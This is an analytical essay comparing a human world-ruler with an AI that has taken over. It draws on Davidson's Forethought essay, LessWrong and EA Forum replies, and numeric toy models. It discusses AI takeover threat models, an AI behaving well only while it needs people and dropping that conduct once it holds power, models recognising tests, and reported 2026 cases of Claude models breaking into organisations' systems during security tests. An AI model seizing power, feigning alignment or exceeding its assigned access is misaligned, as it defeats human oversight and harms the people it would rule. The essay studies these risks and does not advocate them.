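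Hanson argues, in reply to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, that a central authority strong enough to limit competition for centuries could itself become the permanent ruler. MacAskill hopes for a long period in which humanity is safe and can reflect on its values before making irreversible choices. He accepts that this would require locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. An expiry date on the authority's power would reduce the danger of permanent rule only if other powers could still force it to give up control when the date came.

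## A single human ruler compared with a ruling AI

Suppose one person has seized control of the world and nobody else can remove them. The world can then change course only if that person is willing to change. The premise that human rule can change therefore depends entirely on the ruler's character, and an AI might have a better character.

Tom Davidson defends this possibility in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 and Forethought later published in revised form. He only leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, and his most direct evidence comes from models that are well out of date. But he gives good reasons not to assume that a human ruler would be better.

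### How people and AI systems get their values

Davidson compares how humans and AIs acquire their values. Evolution favoured people who were selfish or cruel whenever it benefited them and they could get away with it. Growing up in a society corrects some of this, but other people can't read a child's thoughts or watch the child all the time. Developers can monitor a model throughout its training, including much of its reasoning, and try to reward only good behaviour. They can also reward far more examples of good behaviour than anyone experiences in a lifetime. Davidson found the models of early 2025 humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind, and thought their training explained why.

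In the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay, one commenter objects that evolution did not simply make people selfish. People often offer an even split in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. The commenter also suspects that AI agents would behave much as people do under the same incentives. Davidson replies that their incentives are different, because a company's reputation depends on how millions of copies of its model behave, which gives the company a strong reason to prevent misconduct.

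Another commenter collected experiments in which language models played such games. GPT-3.5 was fairer than human players in the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split the money. It also cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. But results varied between models. When researchers simulated several generations of agents that could donate to each other, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those running on GPT-4o ended up giving nothing. The commenter points out that the models had no use for the money, so they gave up nothing of value by being generous.

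Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over the world to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler. It might handle threats from other powers better, or be more careful with technologies that could devastate civilisation. He considers this a very big advantage, but a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid the same mistakes.

### What a successful takeover reveals

Most people would not take over the world if they could, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either. The Forethought essay therefore compares the kind of person who would with the kind of AI that would, which makes both look worse than a typical person or AI.

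An AI takeover would mean that training had failed in some important way. The values of future AI are also much harder to predict than those of people, most of whom like happiness, games and friendship. Greater uncertainty makes the worst cases worse. Suppose that moral quality follows a bell curve in both groups, that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that any person or AI system below −1 seizes power. With these invented numbers, the AI systems that seize power average −2.8 and the people who do average −1.5, even though AI systems are better than people on average.

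Davidson thinks this calculation is too pessimistic about AI, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on their restraint, such as their respect for the law and for other people's freedom. An AI might have fairly good goals but no such restraint. Suppose the same share of each group seizes power as before, but it is those with the least restraint who do it. If the correlation between restraint and moral quality is 0.8 in people and 0.3 in AI, the average moral quality is −1.2 for human usurpers and −0.1 for AI usurpers. The AI usurpers are again worse on average if the correlation in AI is above about 0.6, but nobody knows what it would be.

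Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, thinks Davidson's view is correct if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. In Forethought's LessWrong discussion, he argues that the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely a takeover is and how bad the AI's values would be afterwards. Suppose easy and hard alignment are equally likely, and the chance of a takeover is 2% if alignment is easy and 30% if it is hard. Suppose also that the resulting AI civilisation would be worth 0.5 in the easy case and 0.05 in the hard one. If a takeover happens, there is then a 94% chance that alignment was hard, so the expected value of the AI civilisation is only about 0.08, compared with 0.275 if we average the two values.

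Another commenter points out that alignment research makes the most difference in borderline cases, so the best comparison may be between a world that only just failed to solve alignment and one that only just succeeded. A nearly aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values, which favours Davidson's side.

Human usurpers are also an unusual group. Davidson expects many of them to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate others. AI could make these traits even more common among usurpers, because someone with an obedient AI army wouldn't have to persuade soldiers and officials to follow them. In the past, that requirement probably kept out some people whom nobody could bear to work with.

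However, rulers are often brutal to stay in power, so Davidson thinks a ruler with complete security and great wealth might behave better than they did while gaining power. Some people might also seize power for fear that someone worse would do it first.

A successful human takeover would also suggest that alignment was probably going well, because AI systems capable enough to conquer a country had handed it to the person giving the orders. One participant in a related online discussion concludes that human takeovers would mostly happen in worlds where AI would not otherwise have taken over. Another doubts this, since a misaligned AI might keep serving a human leader for as long as the leader was useful. People careless enough to allow a coup would probably also have neglected alignment.

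This disagreement affects what a human takeover should be compared with. Suppose that a future under a human tyrant and a future under a ruling AI are each worth 0.2, and a good future is worth 1. If every human takeover prevents an AI takeover, nothing is lost. But if eight in ten instead prevent a good future, the average loss per human takeover is 0.64.

### Whether an AI's good conduct would last

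Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that developers will train future AI differently. Much of the kindness he admired came from training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expects them to rely more on tasks that software scores automatically, such as games and programming problems. This training could teach an AI to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid anything unnecessary for the task. An AI with only these drives might fill the universe with something of almost no value to people.

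He still expects some training in good behaviour to remain, so he thinks such an AI would create a lot of value while wasting large parts of the future. The amount of this training could depend on the AI's job. A company might train an AI counsellor mostly to be kind, but give an AI that manages warehouses very little of this training. In Forethought's version, Davidson suggests training programming models in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes checking how they treat people as well as whether the code works.

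Hubinger expected this change in training to make alignment much harder. Another commenter in Forethought's LessWrong discussion points out that neural networks often learn goals their developers did not intend. One network that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong, but the commenter suspects that people will find the mistaken goals of more complex systems harder to understand. Davidson doubts that AI will have such alien goals, because he thinks people and AI use similar concepts. But an AI could understand human concepts and still not care about human welfare.

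An AI might also behave well only while it needs people. One commenter compares Claude to an alien that has landed on Earth, realised that people will kill it if it isn't nice, and would follow its own values once it had absolute power. Another asks whether there is any evidence that Claude would turn nasty if someone convinced it that it ruled the world, and argues that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has effectively become that role. That argument is fair for the situations people have tested, but ruling the world is very different from anything in training, so good behaviour in ordinary conversations is little evidence of how Claude would rule.

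Evidence from 2026 partly supports Davidson's doubts. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests resembled the single-minded AI that he fears automated training could produce. But they pursued nothing beyond their assigned tasks, so the incidents are not evidence of cruelty. An AI ruler this single-minded might waste most of the future without wanting to hurt anyone.

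The incidents can't show what a model would do once it no longer needed people. Researchers could try to convince a model that it already ruled the world, but a capable model might realise it was being tested.

### What a human ruler would want from other people

Several replies in Forethought's LessWrong discussion give reasons to prefer a human ruler, even a bad one. One commenter argues that once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people. They may want others to love them, admire them or cower before them, but none of this is possible if everyone else is dead. Almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct, whereas a misaligned AI might cause extinction in pursuit of some other goal.

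Another commenter replies that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed its cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

AI companions would make such a replacement easier. The same commenter expects that developers could make them funnier, braver, friendlier or more attractive than any person, which would give an uncaring dictator little reason to keep human company. The first commenter thinks the desire for human relationships is too deep for most people to accept a substitute, but admits that people's attachment to chatbots is some evidence against this. The argument that a ruler will need other people is therefore weakest for the rulers who care least about them. Even a ruler who needs people may need only a few, or may need them to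 be afraid.

Still, a tyranny with survivors is very different from extinction. As long as some people are alive, the ruler could have a change of heart and free them. Survivors preserve option value here only in this sense, since they can't free themselves.

Another reply in the discussion is that human rulers sleep, can be injured and eventually die, which gives them reasons to cooperate, and that their children may be kinder than they are. However, AI might protect rulers from assassins, let them go without sleep and stop them from ageing.

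If rulers die, their heirs could matter a great deal, because they were not selected for willingness to seize the world. In the first bell-curve example, human usurpers averaged −1.5. If the correlation between parents' and children's moral quality were 0.3, those usurpers' children would average about −0.5. This advantage disappears if the ruler never dies, and it shrinks if the ruler chooses the most ruthless child as heir.

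### How much value each outcome might keep

In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, for the best argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the replies, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a future under AI that had taken over would keep 10–30% of the value of one under human control, and that a future under aliens would keep 50–90%.

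Barnett found it bizarre to expect more from aliens than from AI, since developers train AI on human data and try to give it good values. Greenblatt again pointed to selection, because a takeover would suggest that those efforts had failed. He also said he could imagine learning facts about AI that would make him feel much better about a takeover. Barnett estimated that building unaligned AI immediately would be 15% as valuable as building aligned AI immediately, so his view was closer to Greenblatt's than it first seemed. Both called their views tentative, and Greenblatt estimated he had spent about a day thinking about the question.

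Greenblatt was comparing AI rule with human control in general, but a single ruler could be far worse than humanity as a whole. Another EA Forum commenter guesses that humanity would use about 50% of its resources selfishly, and that simply extrapolating from billionaires suggests 90%. If selfish spending creates no value and the rest is equally well spent, a ruler who behaved like a billionaire would produce only a fifth as much value as human control, which is in the middle of Greenblatt's range for AI.

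These guesses can go into the break-even model. Since outsiders can't remove the ruler, the chance of recovery is now the chance that the ruler eventually chooses a good future. The table shows how high this chance has to be for human rule to match AI rule.

| Value of human rule if the ruler never changes | AI rule worth 0.1 | AI rule worth 0.2 | AI rule worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None needed | None needed | 13% |
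| 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| −1 | 55% | 60% | 65% |

For human rule to be as good as AI rule, a merely selfish ruler needs little or no chance of changing for the better, but a ruler who makes the world worse than nothing needs about a 50% chance.

### Whether a ruler would change or step down

AI might make it easier for a selfish ruler to do good. Until now, even the most powerful people have had to worry about losing power, and helping others has required some sacrifice. A ruler with superintelligence could order it to make everyone's life better while giving up almost nothing. On this view, a ruler only needs to want to help people slightly more than to hurt them. This is reasonable for food and medicine, but many people have strong opinions about how others should live, and a ruler who wanted to help might force those opinions on everyone.

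Good advice would help only if the ruler asked for it. An honest AI could tell a ruler what frightened subordinates would not, but someone who had just seized control of the world would probably first ask how to keep it. A ruler could take an AI's advice on how to achieve a goal while refusing to discuss whether the goal was good.

A few rulers have given up power voluntarily. The Roman general Sulla won a civil war, became dictator in 82 BC and had many of his opponents killed, but he resigned within three years. In Bhutan, King Jigme Singye Wangchuck pushed his country towards democracy and abdicated in 2006, before its first parliamentary elections in 2008. He inherited his throne, so he did not go through the selection that makes usurpers worse than average. Sulla is the more encouraging example because he had seized power himself, although Julius Caesar later reportedly mocked him for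 resigning.

Many dictators stay in office because they fear prison or death if they leave. Loyal AI could remove that fear by guarding a ruler in retirement and taking orders from nobody else. This would be safe for everyone else only if the AI guard couldn't put the ruler back in power.

An ageless ruler would have a very long time to change, but also more chances to make change impossible. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 0.1% chance of giving up power and a 0.4% chance of making the regime's values permanent. One of these will eventually happen, with only a 20% chance that the ruler gives up power first. In the table, 20% is enough if AI rule is worth 0.2 or less and the ruler's world is worth 0 or more. It is far too low if the ruler's world is worth −0.5.

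A ruling AI could also change its mind or return power, though one that had seized power against people's wishes would have shown little respect for their right to it. One commenter in Forethought's LessWrong discussion proposes an AI guardian that governs for a fixed term, after which people can choose a different model or end the arrangement. Other commenters doubt that an AI that kept learning would stay trustworthy, and prefer one that could not change. People would appoint the proposed guardian and could replace it, so the proposal gives little reason to expect that an AI that had taken over would give up power.

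An AI takeover might instead turn out well without any recovery. Davidson thinks developers might give an AI good values but fail to make it averse to seizing power. People might live well under such an AI even if it never gave them back control.

### How deliberate cruelty could reverse the ranking

A 20% chance of a change of heart raises the value of a selfish ruler from 0.2 to 0.36, above an AI worth 0.2. But this calculation leaves out rulers who would deliberately make people suffer. An AI indifferent to people might kill them or waste the future, but it would have little reason to keep them alive and torment them. People hurt each other out of revenge, jealousy or sadism, and often persuade themselves that the victims deserve it. Forethought counts this as an important reason human takeover might be worse.

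Suppose a cruel ruler would create a future worth −1, as bad as a good future is good. A human ruler is then worse than the AI if the chance of such cruelty exceeds 12%. If the cruel future were worth −5, the threshold would be 3%. Whether a future could be that bad depends partly on one's ethical views, since some people think extreme suffering matters far more than an equal amount of happiness.

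A ruling AI could also cause enormous suffering, perhaps because someone had trained it to be vengeful or because it made threats and carried them out. If the AI had a 5% chance of creating a future worth −1, the expected value of its rule would fall to 0.14, and the human ruler would remain the better choice until the chance of human cruelty reached 16%. The ranking therefore depends on how much more likely a person is to be cruel than an AI is, and people who agree about the typical ruler could still disagree about that.

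A ruler's cruelty might also be limited in scale. One commenter argues that even terrible people mostly care about what happens near them, so the people around the ruler might suffer horribly while distant galaxies had fairly good civilisations. Another commenter replies that many people have ugly political beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a ruler obsessed with survival might send machines to turn every reachable galaxy into stored energy. Converting the galaxies would waste them but not fill them with suffering. Cruelty on a cosmic scale would require a ruler who wanted strangers to suffer in places no one could ever visit, or who gave a vindictive order to AI that carried it out everywhere.
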